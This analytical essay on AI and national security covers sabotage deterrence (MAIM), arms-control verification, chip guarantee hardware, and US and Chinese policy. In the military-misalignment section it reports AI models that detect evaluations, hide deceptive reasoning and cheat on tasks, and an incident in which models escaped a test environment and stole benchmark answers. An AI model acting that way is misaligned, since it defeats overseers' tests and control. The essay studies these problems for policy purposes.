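The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the same strategy paper, by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that a state won't make an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI because it can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

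The argument begins with fear of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds it and keeps control may have its rivals at its mercy, while losing control would put everyone in danger. So an official who worries about a dominant enemy and a researcher who worries about loss of control both have reason to want the project stopped.

For the threat to deter, a rival has to learn in time that the project exists, where it runs and when it is nearing a dangerous stage. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine a system that does research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and a rival that noticed late would have little time to respond.

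The rival must also make clear what it won't tolerate and how it will respond. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses that both sides know in advance. The ladder starts with covert operations that spoil a training run, moves up to open cyberattacks on data centres, and ends with missile strikes. The rival needs the means to carry these out, and the state building the AI has to believe the rival would use them.

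A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how demanding this is. Let *d* be the chance that the rival detects the project in time, *w* the chance that it is willing to act and *s* the chance that its sabotage works. The project then fails with probability *p* = *d* × *w* × *s*. If success is worth *V* to the builder and sabotage would cost it *C*, the bid isn't worth making when

(1 − *p*)*V* < *pC*, which rearranges to *V*/*C* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

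| Value of *d*, *w* and *s* (each) | Chance *p* that sabotage stops the project | Largest *V*/*C* that the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51% | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 6.0 |

Carrying out the threat takes detection, resolve and successful sabotage, so even if each is fairly likely, the chance of all three is mediocre. If the prize is lasting dominance, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it could be, *V* is very large, and the threat deters only if all three are nearly certain or the losses are enormous. But *V* is smaller for a government that believes it would probably lose control of the system. Good evidence about loss of control would therefore strengthen deterrence, and safety researchers are most likely to produce it.

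Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the alternatives are worse. They expect a voluntary pause to fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would leave each side afraid of the other's secret work. They also expect that an American project to monopolise superintelligence would fail, because satellites would easily find its compound and China wouldn't wait for it to finish.

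The nuclear comparison has a weakness. Under mutual assured destruction, a first strike can destroy cities but not the weapons needed to retaliate, so the attacker gains nothing. Under MAIM, the AI project itself is exposed, so an attack removes what the attacker fears. Only the prospect of losing its own project in return holds the attacker back. Karl Mueller, a strategist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept that exchange, like a chess player who gives up a rook for a queen.

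### The objections to sabotage as a deterrent

The critics' most basic complaint is that red lines for AI are hard to draw. A nuclear test happens at a definite moment, but AI research may become automated gradually, with no single day on which it crosses a line. If a state draws its line too early, it threatens ordinary commercial work, and if it draws the line too late, the rival's project may already have succeeded. Mueller adds that an exact line makes a threat more believable but lets a rival safely go right up to it. Leaders also dislike binding themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out red-line threats over the past decade.

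Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They consider preparing cyberattacks on data centres a well-defined technical task, but call setting thresholds and signalling intent "wicked problems" that need continual adjustment. Their escalation ladder helps somewhat, because a state that misjudges a rival's project can begin with a mild response. But it also gives a determined builder time to protect itself before the severe responses begin.

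Hidden or scattered projects are a further difficulty. Sarah Kreps points out in the same collection that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because much of the progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters. Mueller thinks even a willing government would find it hard to make the American industry vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, because the industry is so large and has so much spare capacity. Private companies own most of it and would have to agree.

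One proposal for monitoring a rival's programme relies on transparency into data centres and on the difficulty of hiding a very large facility. This is convincing for a single government compound in a desert. It is much weaker for research spread across ordinary commercial data centres, because a satellite can photograph a building but not the work inside it.

Better protection of AI projects could also make deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising, since it would slow both sides instead of speeding them up. But the paper warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a problem for agencies and safety researchers, who both want stronger defences around model weights, because many defences against theft also prevent sabotage.

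The most serious objection to MAIM is that it encourages states to strike early. If a project is easiest to sabotage before it is finished, states have a reason not to wait. When an attack takes few resources and carries little risk, a state may try it even if it will probably fail. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker that expects to stay anonymous. Baum and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear deterrence, as Sophia Hatz recounts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They suggested that states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, which would protect the projects that MAIM leaves exposed.

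Hendrycks and colleagues reply that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, whether or not anyone approves. States have considered crippling a rival's programme before, as the United States seriously did with China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Writing about sabotage doesn't create the temptation to attempt it, but moving data centres away from people and opening them to rivals would make attacks easier and less politically risky. Those measures are justified only if the extra deterrence outweighs the extra temptation.

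The strength of that temptation depends on what a state thinks it would lose by coming second. James Fearon, also writing in the collection, doubts that advanced AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker couldn't test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably or keep vital systems off networks. If he is right, a state can lose the race and still be safe from conquest, so it has less reason to risk a war by attacking a data centre. But leaders act on what they believe, even if it is wrong. Mueller advises front-runners not to exaggerate the military power of AI when a rival is already nervous, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

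### Why states rarely agree to inspections

An agreement with inspections could give both sides some of the same protection without sabotage, but such agreements are uncommon. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why they seldom agree to do so.

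Coe and Vaynman found that the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete. A state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors see enough, but a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also shows them how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to catch cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement.

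A simplified version of their model shows how this can allow one agreement and rule out another. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. Cheating gains a state 6 if it goes unnoticed and costs it 4 if inspectors catch it. The state complies when

4*t* ≥ 6(1 − *t*), so *t* must be at least 0.6.

The inspecting state gains 4 from keeping the agreement. If it breaks the agreement to exploit what its inspectors have learned, it gains *m* × *t*, where *m* measures how much militarily useful information comes with the access. It keeps the agreement as long as *m* × *t* is no more than 4.

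One example is a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. The plants are few, large and slow, and they needn't contain many other secrets. If *m* is 5, the inspecting state keeps its word as long as *t* is no higher than 0.8. Any level of inspection between 0.6 and 0.8 satisfies both sides, so an agreement is possible.

Now suppose states may produce the material freely but must not build it into weapons. That work is quick and small in scale, and a state can pass it off as testing conventional explosives. Inspectors would have to search many military bases. If *m* is 10, the inspecting state keeps its word only when *t* is 0.4 or less, but the other side complies only when *t* is at least 0.6. No level of inspection meets both conditions, although both states would gain from the ban. The numbers are invented, but the contrast between the two bans comes from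 Coe and Vaynman.

A limit on the number of AI chips in large data centres resembles the ban on producing fissile material, because inspectors could count equipment without learning much about how a company trains its models. A ban on fully automated AI research looks more like the ban on building weapons. Inspectors enforcing the research ban would have to read code and records of experiments, which include some of a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

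Iraq shows what can happen when no level of inspection suits both sides. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. A state may therefore refuse inspection because it fears how the findings will be used, even if it has no weapon to hide. The United States took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the remaining uncertainty contributed to the invasion of 2003.

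Some agreements need no inspectors because spies and satellites provide enough information. Between the world wars, governments managed to limit large warships, which are hard to hide, but not armies or air forces. A limit well above zero is also easier to enforce than a complete ban, since a small violation changes the balance less. Both points favour capping very large AI projects over banning a line of research everywhere.

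Vaynman's later book explains how domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make an agreement between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. A treaty that looks hopeless under one government may therefore be worth preparing in case the next government will accept it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

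### What engineers could check

No single method can check everything that an AI agreement might cover. The main candidates are at very different stages:

| Method | What it detects | What defeats it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and espionage | Large data centres and their construction | Small, scattered or disguised sites | States already use both |
| Location reports from chips | Chips that smugglers have moved | False signals, and chips without the feature | Mostly a matter of upgrading the chips' built-in software |
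| Chip registry and factory oversight | Missing chips and tampering during manufacture | Secret factories and old stockpiles | Possible, but needs a new international body |
| Guarantee processors on chips | Breaches of agreed rules on training or use | Physical tampering, hidden flaws in the design, unregistered chips | Parts exist; tamper protection is immature |
| Tests of a model's behaviour | Dangerous abilities that the model shows | A model that behaves differently under test | In regular use |
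| Probes of a model's internal workings | Some signs of deception | Lack of access to the weights; gaps in the science | Research stage |

Guarantee processors come closest to revealing only whether a state is complying. Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe them in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor. Outsiders could use this processor to verify claims about the chip's activity, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Ideally the inspecting state would be able to do this without seeing the model's weights, training data or code.

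A cheat would then either tamper with the devices or use ordinary chips outside the system. To catch tampering, Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of rival blocs in the factories and taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices and 95 per cent for 3,000, but less than 10 per cent for 100.

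Secretly training a powerful model would take many compromised chips, so inspecting a sample of chips is a serious obstacle to it, but stealing a finished model may take only one. The system is therefore much better at enforcing limits on large training runs than at preventing the theft of weights. Its designers expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for secret factories and stockpiles even if a treaty succeeds.

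Rival states would also have to trust the design. Each might suspect the other of planting a hidden flaw, and commercial chips rarely get the scrutiny an arms agreement would need. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could develop a new design together and make each other justify every choice. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every chip, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted. Physical protection is the least mature part, because engineers can't prove that a seal is secure the way they can sometimes prove software correct. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but that high assurance would take longer.

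Checking what a model is for, or whether it is safe, is harder than measuring how much computing went into it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 legal and policy instruments, many of which call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden goals. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it has no hidden goal, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

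Looking inside a model may help inspectors detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu report a laboratory experiment in which simple statistical detectors, reading a model's internal activity, caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. At that rate, a million honest answers would still produce about 10,000 false alarms. The detectors also require access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent testers don't normally get under current rules. A state that let a foreign inspector run them would be exposing the parts of its model it most wants to protect.

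Vaynman and Volpe reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most capable general-purpose models because an inspector with full access to a frontier model might learn about a country's industry and its armed forces at once. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could visit a power station and learn little about a country's conventional forces. The objection is strong for agreements about what a model does, but weaker for those that cover only how many chips a state has or how large its training runs are, because guarantee processors could verify both without revealing the model to anyone.

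### When secrecy helps and when openness does

Jervis's example of submarines shows that secrecy can be stabilising, because each side feels safe when the other can't find its submarines. Rivals can still safely tell each other how many they have, since the number doesn't help anyone to sink them. For AI, the equivalent would be to disclose the size of training runs, the number of chips and the results of safety tests, while keeping weights, network defences and building layouts secret.

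Under MAIM, a state that relies on sabotage needs to know where a rival's systems run and how to disable them, which is information that an arms-control inspector should avoid collecting. It will be hard to pursue both policies towards the same country, because a government that expects sabotage will see every inspector as scouting for targets, as Iraq did. An agency that wants inspections may therefore have to give up some of its plans for attack, or at least keep them well away from the inspectors.

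Openness is most useful when rivals overestimate each other, as the United States did with Soviet missiles in the 1950s. It is also fairly safe when each side could recover from an attack, because what a rival learns then gives it no reason to strike. Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before very capable AI arrives is the real danger. She would accept faster progress if rivals could track it through published test results and the computing power each project uses. The weakness in her argument, which she acknowledges, is that a state that opens up alone may fall behind one that stays closed.

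Seeing a rival's programme clearly may also prompt an immediate attack, if the programme is close to a decisive lead and easy to destroy. Jervis thought that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their own bombers and missiles were. Such ignorance can keep the peace for a while, but a rival that discovers the project late will have less time to check what it has found and more reason to panic. A side that hides an approaching lead is therefore betting that the secret will last until the project is no longer worth attacking.

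The order in which states act also matters. A government can more safely reveal details of its AI systems once they can survive an attack, because opening up earlier means relying on its rival's restraint. But the rival may not welcome the hardening if it was counting on sabotage to stop a project it considers reckless. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also covers work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

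Of the steps worth taking before then, Mueller singles out developing the ability to trace a covert attack to whoever carried it out. This ability deters sabotage without threatening anyone who isn't planning it, and makes governments less likely to mistake an accident in a data centre for an act of war.

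## What governments and researchers have put in writing

Any idea of stability in AI that the major powers share should appear in their published strategies. The White House and the Pentagon have issued four major texts on AI and national security since October 2024, and China has issued several statements. AI safety researchers have published a large scientific review and a series of open letters. Officials and researchers disagree most about speed and international rules. They agree more on testing, though they often want to test for different things.

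### Speed

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, is the oldest of the American texts and is no longer in force. In it, President Biden warned that the country could lose ground to competitors unless agencies adopted AI with "responsible speed". But it also required agencies to ban some uses and hold "high-impact" uses to minimum standards for testing, training and oversight. Agencies could waive those standards only through a set process.

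In *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), President Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

The Pentagon went further in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, the match between a system's goals and its makers' intentions. His orders require the armed forces to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". His seven priority projects range from office software to AI agents for battle management, including "kill chain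 execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. That is only partly fair. Hegseth also ordered measures of each system's effect on missions and said they would help decide funding, but he did not ask for a separate count of failures. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

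In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from governance to adoption. The shift is real, but Biden also wanted faster adoption, and Trump's memorandum still requires AI to be reliable and controllable, though it never uses the word "safety".

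The boldest request from the AI safety side is in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

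By late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary. The letter doesn't call for a slowdown yet. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no company can credibly slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of rapid progress, has also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

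The letter's cautious wording let people with different aims sign it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collected their reasons. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposes stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

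By an early count, the letter's signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of what some senior people think than of opinion across the companies.

### Testing, and two institutes with new names

Biden made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary tests of frontier models before and after release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", including whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models. Where appropriate, the institute would also examine risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. The NSA and the Department of Energy would run classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

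In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

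The Action Plan, published a month later, shows how the American remit changed. CAISI would still test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, but the White House also asked it to look for backdoors in rivals' AI systems, assess the state of international competition, and check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of the security flaws and political slant of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The plan's section on frontier testing omits privacy, discrimination and autonomy. Testing for loss of control, as Rosen and Covino ask CAISI to do, would therefore restore part of the original remit.

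The change is smaller than the new names suggest, however. The British institute still studies loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. The Action Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood", and that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. The White House proposed a research programme on interpretability, the study of those inner workings, and on ways to control AI systems. It wants this research so that the armed forces can use AI when lives are at stake. Many safety researchers want it too, partly to help decide whether to build more powerful systems at all.

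In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's section on testing frontier models. Officials have another reason to do this testing, because American models are ahead and their dangers are probably a "preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

The government has been less consistent about testing the AI that its own forces use. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles to rapid use. Five months later, Trump gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard testing methods for national security AI. An agency can therefore be keen to test how a model might help an enemy while being impatient with checks on whether it might harm its own side.

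The researchers' main contribution on testing is a shared body of evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), which probably made it easier for so many governments to take part. PR Newswire (2026) lists rapid gains in "autonomous operation" among the main findings, which makes it harder to defend the Action Plan for leaving autonomy out of its section on frontier testing.

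### Secrecy

Biden's memorandum and Hegseth's strategy both have classified annexes, and Trump ordered one for his memorandum. Biden wanted agencies' rules for using AI to be unclassified and public as far as feasible, while Trump asked for the new testing methods to be published only "where appropriate". Trump also told agencies to help companies protect their models by vetting staff, securing data centres and stopping "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

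The White House's Action Plan encourages open-weight models because they could become global standards, which would extend American influence. This is in some tension with the case for guarding weights, and the plan lets developers decide whether to release theirs.

The short open letters barely touch on secrecy. In his own statement, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", asks companies to disclose more about how they train frontier models and use them internally. He says the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions without that information. His request covers the period before release, when agencies most want to keep what they learn secret.

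### International rules

Biden measured American success by global norms as well as technological leadership. He told the State Department to write a strategy for promoting those norms, including guidance on dealing with both competitors and allies. In the Action Plan, the White House complained that too many efforts in the UN and other bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies. It preferred export controls that the United States and its allies adopt together. In his 2026 memorandum, Trump asked for a strategy for working with allies against foreign AI threats, but proposed no common rules for developers.

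China's public position sounds closer to the researchers'. In its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control and supported UN discussions about an international governing body. In a July 2025 action plan, it proposed systems for testing AI risks and sharing information about threats. A Chinese standards committee listed loss of human control as a risk in its September 2024 AI safety framework and discussed it further in a second version a year later.

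These proposals also serve China's national interest. The 2023 initiative opposed exclusive groups and unilateral restrictions, which would include American controls on chip exports. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises it may mean preventing accidents, keeping out foreign spies or protecting the Communist Party's authority. The texts are evidence that China wants to discuss AI risks, but not that it would let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

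The Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures and scientists signed in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, with strong enforcement. The organisers' examples include bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on letting systems copy themselves without human approval. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" starts with the American government instead. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Action Plan as a White House adviser before he joined OpenAI, signed it and suggested that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

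| Text | Speed | Secrecy | Testing | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, 2024 | "Responsible speed" | Classified annex; other rules public where feasible | Voluntary, including autonomy and rights | Promote global norms |
| White House Action Plan, 2025 | Win the race | Guard technology, but encourage open-weight models | Security risks at home; rivals' models | Resist burdensome rules; align allies' controls |
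| Department of War strategy, 2026 | New models within 30 days | Classified annex | Remove obstacles to rapid use | No proposal |
| White House memorandum, 2026 | Adopt "without delay" | Orders a classified annex | Standard methods for agencies | Work with allies against threats |
| China's statements, 2023–2025 | Develop AI and manage its risks | Share information about threats | Build systems to test risks | Central role for the UN |
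| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No recommendation | Public report | Reviews the evidence | No recommendation |
| Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Ban the most dangerous uses and behaviour | No proposal | No detailed scheme | Enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Ban superintelligence for now | No proposal | Scientific consensus on safety first | No mechanism |
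| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Prepare to slow down | No proposal | Develop technical tools for pacing | International effort with US support |

### Misalignment as a military failure

In Hegseth's trade-off, an army gives up some alignment in return for speed. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, agrees with him that the need is urgent but argues that a misaligned system may fail at the job the army bought it to do.

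Armed forces have long dealt with unreliable machines. In 1991 a software error stopped an American Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error through the code, but not through a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data and stores it in up to trillions of numbers.

As a system becomes more capable, it tends to become more reliable, but any misalignment can become more dangerous. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, a more capable version will find them more efficiently. Tests may also miss the fault. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had produced the same behaviour.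 War produces many situations that trainers did not foresee, and a capable enemy will create more of them.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. On certain evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. CNAS acknowledges that models have so far behaved worse in artificial experiments than in ordinary use, but a military buyer needs to know how a system behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

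Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can sometimes spot an intention to deceive there. An agency buying models could make the problem worse if it simply rejects those whose reasoning looks bad, because developers then have an incentive to train models to hide such reasoning.

The most vivid example so far is the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, four months after CNAS published the paper. Two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's systems and steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. No hostile state was involved, but the intrusion was much like one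 a hostile state might attempt. In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited such escapes in calling for mandatory rules on AI in national security and critical infrastructure.

Trump's memorandum addresses part of this problem by requiring systems to be "steerable", so that people can shape their behaviour towards set objectives, and "controllable", so that people can monitor and correct them. These requirements are close to what safety researchers mean by alignment and oversight. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier that withdraws during a war, but it could delay an urgent repair if the supplier discovers that its model is misaligned.

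### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West give a similar warning in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, but they start from the safety engineering of the nuclear age. Engineers in that tradition need a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act, before they can judge whether a machine is safe enough.

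Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found this method. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risk, while elected governments, regulators and the public should decide how much of it to accept. The United States developed these standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West reject the idea that a race with China justifies dropping them. They argue that weak standards would put flawed systems into the armed forces and critical infrastructure, where adversaries could exploit them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise warns that haste without safeguards may expose weaknesses to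 adversaries.

Khlaaf and West also fault the AI safety community. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established engineering and removed much of their meaning. A traditional safety case gives evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so good results on a laboratory's tests are weak evidence of whether it should help choose targets. Khlaaf and West add that this community has used speculative talk of extinction and the supposed race to justify the rapid adoption of military AI.

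That last charge fits companies that sell models to the armed forces and argue that democracies must stay ahead, but not the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, many of whom see extinction as a reason to stop. The criticism about thresholds is stronger because neither the four American texts nor the open letters give a figure for the risk that the public should accept, so "imperfect alignment" could describe almost any level of danger.

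Khlaaf and West want AI models to meet the established thresholds before the armed forces rely on them. CNAS doubts that the methods engineers use to test conventional software can give the same assurance about neural networks. If both are right, many military uses will have to wait until researchers find better methods, a delay Hegseth wants to avoid.

### The case for moving quickly

The best argument for Hegseth's position is that waiting also leads to deaths. CNAS reports that China's armed forces want to use language models throughout their command and intelligence systems. An army that is still testing when a war begins may have to fight with slower intelligence and less practice using AI. Soldiers can't get all of that practice from tests, because they learn what a model gets wrong by giving it real work.

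Much of that work is mundane. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the examples of drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks and predicting when aircraft will need maintenance. People can usually catch and correct mistakes in such tasks. The Pentagon's workforce is also shrinking, so if the department treats AI mainly as a subject for research, it may have too few staff to keep working as it has and lack the tools to work differently.

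New models can be safer as well as more capable. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to cheating on their tasks, according to CNAS, but both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less. An army that took two years to approve each model could be stuck with one that misbehaves more. Automatic updates are also risky, because o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had themselves replaced better-behaved models.

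The case for speed depends on the use, so ranking it above alignment can't suit every project on Hegseth's list. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a month of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. For that 3-point reduction to justify the delay, a failure would have to do more than about 33 times as much harm as the delay. A strike on the wrong building could easily exceed that threshold, but a bad draft of a contract would fall far short of it.

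### What the public texts leave out

Officials may have reasons for haste that they can't publish. If American intelligence knew that a rival was close to fielding a dangerous system, Hegseth's ranking might be more reasonable than it looks. Agencies may also know of failures in their own AI that would make the ranking look worse. Outsiders can't tell whether the secret information supports the ranking on balance, or whether the classified annexes add or loosen safeguards.

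Published promises are also hard to check. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the 2026 memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service. Whether that criticism is fair will depend on contracts and internal guidance, parts of which are secret.

The Decoder reports that daily users of GenAI.mil, the military's platform for generative AI, rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, so the Pentagon has carried out the order to spread AI widely. But Hegseth did not require the Barrier Removal Board to publish its waivers, so outsiders cannot count how many tests the armed forces skipped to reach that number.

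Some of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work with unreleased models and can't disclose everything they have seen, so their alarm may be based on evidence that neither the public nor most officials can examine.

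## What practitioners say in surveys and do in exercises

The people who carry out official national security strategies don't all share the views published in them. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed some of these people, asking more than 70 questions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people who completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026.

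Of the 350 people IST invited, 111 took part. Of these, 87 per cent had served in the US government or still did, typically for about ten years. Participants included former under secretaries, intelligence leaders and retired generals. Nearly half of those with government service had worked in the Pentagon, and about a fifth in the intelligence agencies. But the group leaned towards policy, as about 55 per cent named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise and only 16 per cent named intelligence.

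IST found its respondents through professional contacts and their suggestions. Convenience samples like this tend to contain people who already care about the subject, and 93 per cent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. All were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which released the Statement on Superintelligence, funded the work. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, but a sponsor known for wanting a ban may have discouraged some people from taking part. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences in the results mean little.

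The survey opened after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so any alarm respondents expressed was not a reaction to that breach.

### Faster government, slower models

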